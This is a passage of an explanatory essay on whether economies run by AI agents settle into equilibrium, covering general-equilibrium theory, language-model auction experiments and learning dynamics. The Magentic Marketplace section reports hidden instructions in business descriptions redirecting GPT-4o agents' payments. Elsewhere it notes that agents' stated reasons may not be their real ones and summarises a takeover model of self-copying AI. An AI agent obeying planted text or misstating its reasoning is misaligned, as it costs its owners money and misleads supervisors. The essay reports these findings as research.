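# Will economies increasingly run by AI agents settle into equilibrium or churn?

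## What would it mean for an economy run by AI agents to settle?

An AI agent is software built on a learned model that takes actions, such as buying, selling or setting prices, with little human direction. Each agent in a market adjusts to what the others do, which changes the conditions the others face. Economists have long studied this kind of mutual adjustment among people, and they disagree about whether prices and strategies eventually come to rest or keep changing indefinitely. Deciding which view better describes a market of AI agents first requires defining "coming to rest", which can mean several different things.

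### Equilibrium and churn

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell. Suppose that at a price of *p* dollars a box, shoppers want 100 − 10*p* boxes of strawberries and farmers offer 10*p*. At $3, shoppers want 70 boxes and farmers offer 30, so disappointed shoppers bid the price up. At $5, shoppers want 50 boxes and farmers offer 50, so nobody has a reason to bid differently.

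A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, two shops might each choose a high or a low price. If both choose high, each earns $100 a day, and if both choose low, each earns $70. If only one chooses low, it earns $130 and its rival earns $40. Each shop earns more by choosing low whatever its rival does, so if they play for a single day, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose low, even though both would earn more if they both chose high.

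Rational expectations is the assumption that agents' forecasts are right on average, given how the market works. It matters when people must act before they know the price. Suppose the strawberry farmers decide how much to plant in spring based on the price they expect in summer. If they all expect $6, they grow 60 boxes, but shoppers will buy that many only at $4, so the forecast is wrong. If they all expect $5, they grow 50 boxes and sell them at $5. Only the $5 forecast comes true when everyone holds it. Farmers who expect last summer's price to repeat may never reach it. After a $6 summer they grow 60 boxes and the price falls to $4, so the next year they grow 40 boxes, the price returns to $6, and the cycle repeats.

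This last case is churn in its simplest form. Churn here means lasting movement that the agents' own adaptation keeps going, without outside shocks. It is easy to confuse with other things, because people call a market "unsettled" in at least five different situations:

- Noise around a resting point: the weather pushes the strawberry price to $5.20 or $4.70, and it drifts back towards $5.
- Regular cycles: the farmers' $6, $4, $6, $4.
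- Chaos: prices follow fixed rules yet never repeat, and two simulated markets that start a hundredth of a cent apart soon look unrelated.
- Several possible resting points, with chance choosing among them: every shop in a town ends up on the same payment app, and a few early sign-ups decided which one.
- Herding: many agents act alike, whether they copy one another or reason alike from the same information, as when hundreds of funds sell the same share on the same morning.

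Of these, only cycles and chaos are churn by definition. Noise would stop if outside shocks, such as changes in the weather, stopped. A market with several resting points does settle, although nobody could have predicted where. Herding can settle or churn, since a crowd of buyers may move to one product and stay there, or may keep moving in and out. These differences matter when interpreting experiments, because prices that swing for fifty rounds could be settling or could be in a permanent cycle, and often only a longer run can show which.

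An economy can also settle into a bad outcome. Suppose the two shops compete every day, and each keeps its price high but will lower it permanently if the other ever undercuts. Undercutting then brings in an extra $30 once and costs $30 on every later day. Neither shop will undercut if each values a dollar tomorrow at 50 cents or more today. This cartel is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and customers pay higher prices because of it. Churn, meanwhile, can be a sign of health, since a market that new products never disrupted would be calmer but poorer. When a firm starts selling a much better battery, for example, it upsets its rivals' plans and keeps prices moving for years.

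### Two starting positions

The case for expecting equilibrium depends on the profit motive. In the alternating strawberry market, a farmer who notices the pattern can plant heavily when everyone else is holding back and sell at close to $6. Those extra boxes lower the price in high-price years, and the pattern shrinks as more farmers exploit it. A few alert traders with enough money are sufficient, and their profits give them more to trade with. On this view, AI agents ought to make markets settle faster, because they can look for errors at little expense and without tiring.

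In *Foundations of Complexity Economics* (2021), the economist W. Brian Arthur contrasts standard economics with complexity economics. In standard economics, agents solve a well-defined problem, and equilibrium means that their behaviour is consistent with the overall outcome it produces. Complexity economics assumes that agents face a situation too ill-defined to solve, so they explore, try to make sense of it and react to the outcome, which changes as they react. Arthur likens such an economy to an ecology of forecasts, actions and strategies.

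Strawberry farmers profit from planting against the crowd only while few of them do it. Once many do, the old pattern disappears, their rule loses money, and they look for another, which works until enough of them adopt it. Arthur worked through this logic for people deciding whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded and, with colleagues, for a simulated stock market.

Equilibrium and complexity economists partly agree about whether markets settle. Equilibrium economists know that prices move all the time, but they attribute most of the movement to outside news. Complexity economists accept that some markets settle, and *The Role of Entropy in the Development of Economics* treats equilibrium economics as a special case of the wider theory. According to an account by the Santa Fe Institute, Arthur also admits that complexity does not cure all the limitations of the standard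 theory. Because complexity theory allows for rest, cycles and crashes, it predicts very little until somebody specifies how the agents behave. Equilibrium theory predicts a great deal, but usually by leaving out how a market reaches equilibrium.

The disagreement comes down to whether corrections remove errors faster than they create new ones. There is probably no general answer, because it depends on how quickly the agents adapt, how much they remember and how similar they are to one another. AI agents may differ from people in all three.

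### Which theorems survive?

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) asks what happens to the main results of equilibrium economics when the participants are AI agents. It uses two of those results, the welfare theorems, as a benchmark. The first holds that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The second holds that society can reach any efficient outcome through a market if it first redistributes what people own. Both theorems describe a market already in equilibrium, and neither explains how it gets there.

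AI agents could bring real markets closer to the theorems' assumptions by removing some friction, since they can compare prices for shoppers with almost no effort. But nobody can fully specify what they want, so an agent's choices will differ somewhat from its owner's preferences. Hadfield and Koh describe two harms that can result. The owner may get the wrong goods at the going prices. Worse, prices may stop reflecting what people want, so that producers respond to the agents' mistakes.

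The second kind of damage disappears if markets are large enough that no single buyer moves the price much, and if the agents' mistakes average zero and are independent of one another. If a million agents each buy about one jar of jam too many or too few, at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 1,000 jars. If they all run on one model that leads each to buy an average of a tenth of a jar too many, the total is off by 100,000. Adding more agents makes the random error smaller relative to total purchases, but not the shared error. Arthur's *Some Background to Complexity Economics* describes treating all agents as identical as a simplification that economists adopt to make their mathematics work. When the agents are copies of one model, that assumption is nearly true, and the errors they share add up instead of cancelling.

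In an earlier version of the chapter, Hadfield and Koh discuss a more drastic failure, from a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes. In the model, AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest. If buyers can't reliably tell the mutants from sound machines, the mutants take over. In every stable equilibrium of that model, AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions and isn't a forecast, but it shows that an economy can settle into a stable equilibrium that is terrible for people.

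The idea of Nash equilibrium still applies when the participants are AI agents, but the set of equilibria may change. Programs can inspect each other's decision rules by reading source code, which people can't do with each other's minds. A shop's pricing program could follow the rule "charge the high price if the rival's program is identical to this one, otherwise charge the low price". Two such programs would both charge the high price even if they met only once, and neither owner could gain by substituting a different program. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that an agent's preferences change during play, in which case the equilibrium would change too. They present these as open questions for economists, and nobody yet knows whether most of the theorems hold for AI agents.

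### Three kinds of software

Research on automated markets covers three kinds of participant, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A fixed algorithm follows rules that a person wrote, such as "undercut the cheapest rival by one cent, but never sell below cost". It is not an AI agent in the sense used here because it has learned nothing. Anyone who knows the rules can work out what a market of such programs will do. For example, two shops using that rule will push the price down to cost and leave it there.

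A reinforcement learner starts with no strategy and repeats whatever has earned a reward. Q-learning, the most common method in these studies, keeps a running score for every action in every situation, usually picks the action with the highest score and occasionally tries another. The strategy a learner ends up with depends on how much it experiments and on what its rivals do while it learns. It may need a very long period of training before its behaviour steadies.

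A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model trained on a great deal of human writing, which Hadfield and Koh point out includes economics textbooks. They cite experiments in which such models behave like textbook optimisers, others in which the models share human biases, and further work that disputes whether they have stable preferences at all. Such evidence also ages quickly. In 2024 the best model on one set of strategic reasoning tests, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing, and several generations of stronger models have followed it.

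*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the shift to language models creates problems for supervisors. Existing rules for trading software assume that someone has written down the logic, that the firm's books record the system's state, and that an approved version will respond the same way to the same inputs. Language-model agents break all three assumptions. Their stated reasons may not be the real ones, they carry beliefs between sessions in their own memory, and they can respond differently to identical inputs. The vendor may also update the underlying model.

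A finding about one kind of software is weak evidence about another. If reinforcement learners arrive at high prices because they stopped experimenting too early, we can infer little about a language model that could recognise a pricing game from its first description. If a language model keeps prices high because its instructions stress profit, rewording them might undo the result, but this wouldn't work on a Q-learner, a type of reinforcement learner that takes no written instructions.

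A trading agent's success in a backtest can't show whether a market full of such agents would settle, because a backtest replays past prices, which can't react to the agent's orders. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) collected 185 studies related to language-model trading agents and found 80 that tested agents' actual trading decisions, through backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live trading.

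### How much AI agents buy, trade and price in late 2026

AI agents still make only a tiny share of purchases. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion over the same shopping period in 2025. If its 2026 total was at least as large, agents accounted for at most 0.05% of the money it processed. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the agents' share of Black Friday orders at about one in 6,150, or 0.016%.

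*Agentic BFCM* (2026), by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is that large partly because agents placed very few orders in 2025, and Forter doesn't give their share of all orders. Its breakdown by agent is perhaps more relevant to the question of correlated mistakes. Three companies' products placed nine in ten of the agent orders in the week to 29 November. Meta's Muse, which had launched only in September, placed 53%, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%.

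Purchases by AI agents are hard to count. About 80% of the agent orders that Forter saw in the week of 23 November went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent clicks and fills in forms as a person would. Retailers can see AI agents visiting but can't connect the visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026).

Many more people take shopping advice from AI than let it pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cited a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over Black Friday weekend. If many of those people follow similar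 recommendations, demand could move together even though a human makes every payment.

For finance, the firmest numbers come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to within a year.

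Large trading firms are similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Human traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. However, Ren and colleagues note that some language-model agents already place orders with real money. The British survey counted firms rather than trades, so it doesn't show what share of trading volume passes through AI agents.

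It is even less clear how many prices AI agents set. Hadfield and Koh write that algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms, and they expect AI agents to extend the trend, but they give no percentage for either claim. "Algorithms" also covers everything from a one-line undercutting rule to a trained learning system, so even a reliable count of algorithm-set prices would not show how many were set by AI agents.

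## Do markets find the right price by themselves when language models do the trading?

In the strawberry market, a line of algebra shows that shoppers want as many boxes as farmers offer when the price is $5, but nobody in the market does that algebra. Each shopper knows what a box is worth to them, each farmer knows what it costs to grow one, and the price has to emerge from the offers they make. Economists have studied this process for more than a century, and some researchers now rerun the classic experiments with language models as the traders.

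### A price can exist without anyone reaching it

In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain assumptions, an economy has at least one set of prices at which demand equals supply for every good at once. With a single good, shoppers want more than farmers offer at a very low price and less at a very high price. If neither amount ever jumps as the price changes, the two must match somewhere in between. Arrow and Debreu extended this to many goods whose prices affect one another, but their proof doesn't show how anyone would find the prices at which demand equals supply.

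Kirman (2010), in *Walras’ Unfortunate Legacy*, traces the gap to Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century founder of general equilibrium theory. Walras sometimes treated equilibrium as the solution to a set of equations and sometimes as the end of a process of bidding. He compared the market to "a lake stirred by the wind", whose water seeks its level and never finds it. Kirman argues that by the time of Arrow and Debreu, economists had settled on treating equilibrium as the solution to a set of equations.

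Walras did suggest a process, which he called *tâtonnement*, or groping. The price of a good rises when there is excess demand for it and falls when there is excess supply. At a price of *p* dollars, the excess demand for strawberries is 100 − 20*p* boxes. Suppose the price rises by one cent for each box of shortage. At $3 the shortage is 40 boxes, so the price rises to $3.40. The shortage is then 32 boxes, so the price rises to $3.72. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to $5.

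If the price moved ten cents for each box of shortage or glut, it would jump from $3 to $7, then a glut of 40 boxes would push it back to $3, and the cycle would repeat without end. Smaller steps stop the cycle in this market, but they don't work in every market.

### Apples, bananas and coconuts

*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) showed that markets don't always find the right price by themselves. Its example uses only three goods, and prices adjust smoothly, so overshooting doesn't cause the failure.

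*Stabilizing the Economy* (Goeree and Lindsay, 2012) describes an economy with three goods, which it calls apples, bananas and coconuts, and equal numbers of three types of people. Apple owners each start with one apple and want equal amounts of apples and bananas. Extra units of one without the other are of no use to them. Banana owners want bananas and coconuts in the same way, and coconut owners want coconuts and apples. If all three fruits have the same price, each person sells half of their fruit and buys half of the other one they want, so supply equals demand for every fruit.

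Suppose apples cost $2 while bananas and coconuts cost $1. Demand for apples matches supply even at this higher price, because the price also makes apple owners richer. Each has $2 to spend on apple-and-banana pairs costing $3, so each wants two-thirds of an apple and two-thirds of a banana. Each coconut owner has $1 to spend on coconut-and-apple pairs that also cost $3, and so wants the remaining third of an apple. The apple price therefore stays the same. Bananas are scarce, because banana owners want to keep half of theirs and apple owners want two-thirds of one each, so the rule raises the price of bananas.

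With the coconut price held at $1, apples move into surplus as bananas become more expensive, and the apple price starts to fall. The two prices meet at about $1.69, with bananas still rising. When apples are back at $1, bananas cost $2. The pricing error has moved from apples to bananas, and it keeps moving from fruit to fruit in the same way forever.

The proof is short if all three prices are free to move. People can spend only what they earn, and under this rule that keeps the sum of the squared prices fixed. Choose units so that

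*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² = 3.

At equilibrium, each fruit then has a price of 1, so the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ is also 1. Any other starting point has a smaller product. In this economy the excess demands happen to cancel in a way that keeps the product constant too, so prices that start away from equilibrium can't reach it.

Wanting fruit only in matched pairs is an extreme taste, but Scarf built further examples with more ordinary tastes and judged instability to be relatively common. He also listed cases that economists knew to be stable. The most important is an economy of gross substitutes, where a higher price for one good raises the demand for every other. He left open whether real economies circle, the price rule is wrong, or real tastes are less destabilizing than the ones he chose.

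In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that total demand can look like almost anything even if every individual is a sensible optimiser. The only restrictions are that it can't jump as prices change, it can't depend on whether prices are in dollars or cents, and the value of all the shortages must equal the value of all the surpluses. So an economist who knows that every trader is rational still can't tell whether there is one equilibrium or several, or whether the groping process leads to any of them. For the same reason, making each AI agent a better optimiser wouldn't, on its own, guarantee that prices settle.

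The theorems don't show how often real economies fail to settle, so that question needs experiments. Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, recreated Scarf's economy with people trading in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. Average prices circled in the direction the theory predicts, and converged in a variant where it predicts convergence.

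Goeree and Lindsay repeated the experiment with 180 people in twelve sessions. In the six double-auction sessions, prices circled again. In the other six, each person submitted a schedule of how much they would buy at each price, and a computer solved for the prices that cleared every market. Those prices came close to equilibrium almost at once, averaging 40.6 and 22.2 where the theory gives 40 and 20. In *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, Kumar and Shubik (2004) likewise concluded from theory that the same equilibrium can be stable under one way of adjusting prices and unstable under another. Players who learn from each other in repeated games can circle in a similar way.

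### How much of the work do the rules do?

With a single good, double auctions among people have a far better record. Vernon Smith published the classic experiments in 1962. Each buyer knew only what the good was worth to them, each seller knew only their own cost, and nobody knew the equilibrium price. In the session that later researchers use as a benchmark, equilibrium was $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first round, $2.02 in the third and $2.03 in the last two. Individual trades also moved closer to equilibrium, with their typical distance from $2.00 falling from about 24 cents in round one to 7 cents in round five.

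Smith's subjects could think and learn. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much that mattered by replacing people with programs that chose their bids and asks at random, except that no program could trade at a loss. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and did not plan, yet they captured nearly all the available gains from trade.

The auction's rules explain most of this. A buyer that values the good at $3.25 draws its random bids from a wide range, so it often outbids a buyer that can't go above $1. Low-cost sellers undercut high-cost ones in the same way. The traders with the most to gain tend to trade with each other, and the ban on losses keeps out most of those that shouldn't trade. This evidence suggests that a well-designed market can work even when its traders have very little skill.

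The computer scientist Dave Cliff objected in 1997 that the random traders had faced an easy test. Their average price lands near equilibrium when supply and demand mirror each other, because the errors on the two sides cancel. In a lopsided market, the average misses equilibrium. Suppose every seller has a cost of $1 and sellers outnumber buyers. Competition should bring the price down to $1, but random sellers never ask less than $1 and nearly always ask more, so the average stays too high however long they trade. When Cliff gave the programs a simple rule for adjusting their profit margins in response to recent offers, their prices approached equilibrium. The market's rules alone can get goods to roughly the right buyers, but finding the right price seems to take at least a little learning.

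Language models can do a great deal more than adjust a margin, so one might expect them to find a single-good double auction easy.

### Twenty-two traders running on one model

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran Smith's experiment with language models as the traders. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers and ran for five rounds. The buyers' values ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, as did the sellers' costs, so the equilibrium was a price of $2.00 and six trades a round. Every trader in a market used the same model. The researchers ran ten markets each with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have since replaced all three at the frontier.

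Up to 300 times per round, the software randomly picked a trader who hadn't yet traded. The trader saw its own value or cost, the best bid and ask so far, and the history of all offers. It could then make an offer. A bid at or above the best ask produced an immediate trade at the ask price. A bid between the best bid and the best ask became the new best bid. The exchange rejected lower bids. The same rules applied to sellers in reverse.

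In the results below, dispersion is the typical distance of trades from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. Each cell gives the value for round one, then for round five.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, one session) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | no figure |
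| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |

None of the three models matched the human traders. Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices closed in on equilibrium as the humans' did, and by round five they were about as close as those of Smith's subjects in round one. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prices moved up and down without a clear trend, and efficiency dropped to 36% and 58%, respectively, in round four.

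Cliff's objection applies to the price column. Because this market is perfectly symmetric, errors by buyers and sellers tend to cancel, so an average near $2.00 is weak evidence that the market has found its price. GPT-5.4's trades averaged exactly $2.00 in round one, but its traders missed more than half of the possible gains. The dispersion and efficiency figures are better evidence.

The number of trades can also be misleading. The five best pairings of buyer and seller in this market are worth a total of $7.50, and the sixth adds nothing because the buyer values the good at $2.00 and the seller's cost is also $2.00. Five trades are therefore enough for full efficiency. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 6.2 trades, so some of its markets had more than six, which can happen only if someone traded who would have stayed out at the equilibrium price.

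### Why did the small model come closest?

Most of the agents' offers beat the previous best by one cent, the smallest possible improvement. At that pace, a round's 300 turns can narrow the gap between the best bid and best ask by at most $3.00. Some markets kept moving because agents were willing to accept the other side's price. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap was almost zero, so many rounds ended before all the profitable trades were made. Buyers running on GPT-5.4 mini would accept the seller's price when the gap was about 25 cents. Nearly 40% of their improved bids were raises of more than 25 cents, while over 90% of the improved offers from sellers on the same model were one-cent cuts. The buyers' impatience probably explains both why that market worked and why its prices stayed above $2.00.

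Greater intelligence alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.4's agents were greedier, because they also made a mistake that a shrewd bargainer wouldn't. When one side of the market had made the first offer, the first GPT-5.4 agent to answer from the other side nearly always opened at its own limit, which gave away its whole profit and left it no room to improve its offer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's markets were the most efficient of the three in round one but became less efficient with experience. Its agents accepted gaps of around 50 cents, so holding out for pennies doesn't explain the decline, and Struski and colleagues don't establish what does. They also warn that they didn't design the study to isolate the effect of model size.

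Several features of the experiment limit how much we can conclude from it. Agents were told to maximise their profit, but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. They knew that a cap on offers could end the round, but not what the cap was, so they couldn't judge how long they could safely wait. A higher cap might have let GPT-5.4 finish more of its trades. Struski and colleagues accept this, but reply that a slow market wastes gains and gives unreliable prices until it reaches equilibrium. That seems fair, since people needed only five rounds to reach it.

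The human data come from one session more than sixty years ago, which is compared with averages over ten model runs. The benchmark includes no efficiency figure for that session, so the claim that people would have traded more efficiently rests on the dispersion of their prices and on other experiments. Comparing the models with people trading through the same interface, or with Gode and Sunder's random traders, would have been a stronger test. The random traders would have cost almost nothing to run, and in Gode and Sunder's markets they captured a larger share of the gains than any of the three models did here.

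The best-supported conclusion seems to be that we can't assume language-model traders will reach the competitive price if left alone. This affects research on collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that GPT-4.1 sellers collude more when they can talk to one another. If agents that aren't colluding also end up above the competitive price, a high price alone is weak evidence of collusion.

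### Newer models under a different rule

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better in another auction. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in markets of three buyers and three sellers. All the agents named one price at the same time and could not revise it, so one-cent haggling was impossible. A computer then paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid covered the ask.

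When agents also knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro's markets achieved 97% of the possible gains, Claude Opus 5.5's 94.6% and Grok 4.7's 97.4%. The comparison with Struski's 58% to 83% for Gemini isn't exact, because Struski's traders had no ranking and many more rivals. Still, the difference suggests that the failure in the continuous auction came at least partly from a poor fit between the model and the rules rather than a general inability to trade.

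The researchers then revealed everybody's exact values and costs. An agent could have used this information to work out the equilibrium price, but efficiency fell to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.1% for Grok 4.7. The auction still paired agents who could have gained from trading. But sellers on all ten models asked for more above their costs than before, buyers on nine of the ten bid further below their values, and many bids no longer covered the asks. Claude Sonnet 5's efficiency barely changed, falling from 93.6% to 92.0%. Full disclosure also lowered efficiency by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points when Erdogan and colleagues mixed different models in one market. Each auction happened only once, so the agents could not learn that their demands were too high.

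### Shopping for dinner and selling a broken bike

Most buying happens outside auctions, where a shopper has to find sellers, ask questions and compare offers, and any of these steps can fail. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole sequence in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the market's larger version, 100 customer agents looked for meals or building contractors among 300 business agents. A customer gained only if the purchase included every item and feature it had asked for, such as outdoor seating, and gained more the less it paid.

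When the software gave each customer the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome, but they did worse with an ordinary text search. Longer lists of results also made outcomes worse, although in standard theory extra options can't hurt a buyer, who is free to ignore them. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' total gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

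A bias towards the first offer probably contributed. In tests where several businesses sent proposals, agents took the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. This weakens price competition, because a restaurant that cuts its price wins no customers if they have already accepted a faster reply. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market would gain more from responding quickly than from improving what they sell. Some of the weaker models were also swayed by what a business wrote rather than what it offered. Hidden instructions in a business description could redirect all the payments of agents running on GPT-4o to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt at manipulation.

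All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The market was static and no agent learned from its earlier purchases, so the study shows how well agents choose among the offers they are given, but not whether prices would improve over time.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's own employees in December 2025. An agent interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, then bargained for them in a chat channel without checking back. In the run for which employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees rated the deals as fair on average.

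Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them some people were represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they were at a disadvantage.

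The bike's price depended on which model did the bargaining, though in a competitive market rival offers should keep that from mattering much. Nobody knows which of the two prices was right, because second-hand goods like these have no known equilibrium price. A one-week trial among colleagues also gives prices little time to converge.

### Prices as a way to organise a team

Market prices have worked better for AI agents in a setting where one designer controls everything. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which 10 to 17 agents work together on one task. At each stage, the agents bid virtual money for the right to act next. Agents whose actions help finish the task earn money and get more chances to act, while agents that keep making useless contributions lose money and may eventually be removed.

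A group of agents built on the Llama 3.1 model started at 15.9% accuracy on a set of maths problems and reached 57% after practice, compared with 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market design, such as the auctions, so the bidding seems to have contributed.

Prices have a simpler function in this system than in Smith's auction. They only have to identify the agent most likely to help with the next step, and the designers decide what earns a reward and can check the result against a known answer. In a market between independent owners, no one sets a common goal, and an agent that bargains badly loses its owner's money instead of virtual credits. The Kempner researchers may soon loosen their control, as one of them, Chloe Huangyuan Su, wants a later version in which the agents propose changes to the rules.

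## Can agents that learn from one another reach an equilibrium?

Prices cycled in Scarf's economy because each correction in one market threw another out of balance. Strategies can cycle in a similar way, since a player who adjusts to the others gives them a reason to adjust in turn. Game theorists have studied this since the 1950s by giving every player a rule for learning from experience and working out how the players' strategies change over time.

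### Matching pennies, round by round

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins $1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins $1 from Alice if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, because if either player favours one side, the opponent can exploit it.

Suppose neither of them knows this. Each keeps one score for heads and one for tails. After every round, each adds to both scores what that choice would have earned on average against its opponent's current mix of heads and tails. Each plays the higher-scoring choice more often, 62% of the time when it leads by $1 and 73% when it leads by $2.

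Alice starts by playing heads 60% of the time, and Bob starts at 50%. Heads and tails both earn Alice nothing on average against Bob's even mix, so she keeps her mix the same. Bob would lose 20 cents a round with heads and gain 20 cents with tails, so he cuts heads to 45%. Now tails pays better for Alice too, and over the next three rounds she cuts heads to 58%, 53% and 46%. She continues past 50% because by then Bob is playing tails 63% of the time, so tails still earns her more.

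| Round | Alice plays heads | Bob plays heads | Alice's average so far | Bob's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 37% | 58% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 51% | 47% | 42% |
| 12 | 57% | 78% | 45% | 52% |
| 16 | 85% | 36% | 54% | 53% |
| 20 | 34% | 8% | 55% | 45% |
| 24 | 4% | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| 28 | 29% | 97% | 43% | 49% |

The swings get larger, but the averages never stray more than about ten percentage points from 50%. If Bob had played heads far more than half the time overall, heads would have a large lead in Alice's scores, so she would almost always play it, and Bob would be moving to tails. Over longer runs, the averages get closer to 50% while the swings continue.

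Anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that Alice and Bob were near equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists proofs that this happens much more widely. Average play can converge while actual play moves outward, repeats itself or is chaotic.

### Forgetting helps

Alice and Bob's rule is a special case of experience-weighted attraction, which economists have fitted to the behaviour of people in experiments. In the version that Galla and Farmer (2011) use in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, the score *Q*ᵢ of move *i* changes each round according to

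*Q*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − α) *Q*ᵢ(*t*) + *u*ᵢ(*t*),

where *u*ᵢ(*t*) is what the move would earn on average against the other player's current mix. The player then chooses move *i* with probability

*x*ᵢ = e^(β*Q*ᵢ) / Σₖ e^(β*Q*ₖ).

The memory loss α is the share of the old score that a player forgets each round. The intensity of choice β sets how strongly a player responds to differences in score. If β is zero, every move is equally likely, and if β is very large, the player almost always picks the move with the highest score. Alice and Bob have α = 0 and β = 0.5.

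Close to the 50–50 point, each round of matching pennies multiplies the players' distance from it by about √((1 − α)² + β²). For Alice and Bob this factor is 1.12, so the distance grows by 12% a round. If they forgot 20% of their old scores every round, the factor would be 0.94 and they would spiral inward. The threshold is a memory loss of about 13% a round. Long memories destabilize play here because old scores reflect how the opponent used to play, so a player keeps acting on a large lead built up in the past after conditions have changed.

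However, forgetful players can settle far from the Nash equilibrium. Each of the two shops from earlier earns $30 more from the low price, whatever its rival does. But if they remember only the last round and have β = 0.01, each settles on choosing the low price 57% of the time. With a memory loss of 10%, each would choose it 95% of the time. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) found this trade-off across all games with two players and two moves. Players who forget quickly or respond weakly settle, possibly far from the Nash equilibrium. Those who respond quickly reach an equilibrium in many games, but in games like matching pennies they usually end up in cycles or mild chaos.

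AI agents can store complete records and react to tiny differences in profit, so their learning might well be unstable. But their designers can change both their memory and their sensitivity to profit, and none of these studies estimated α or β for a language model.

### From pennies to chaos

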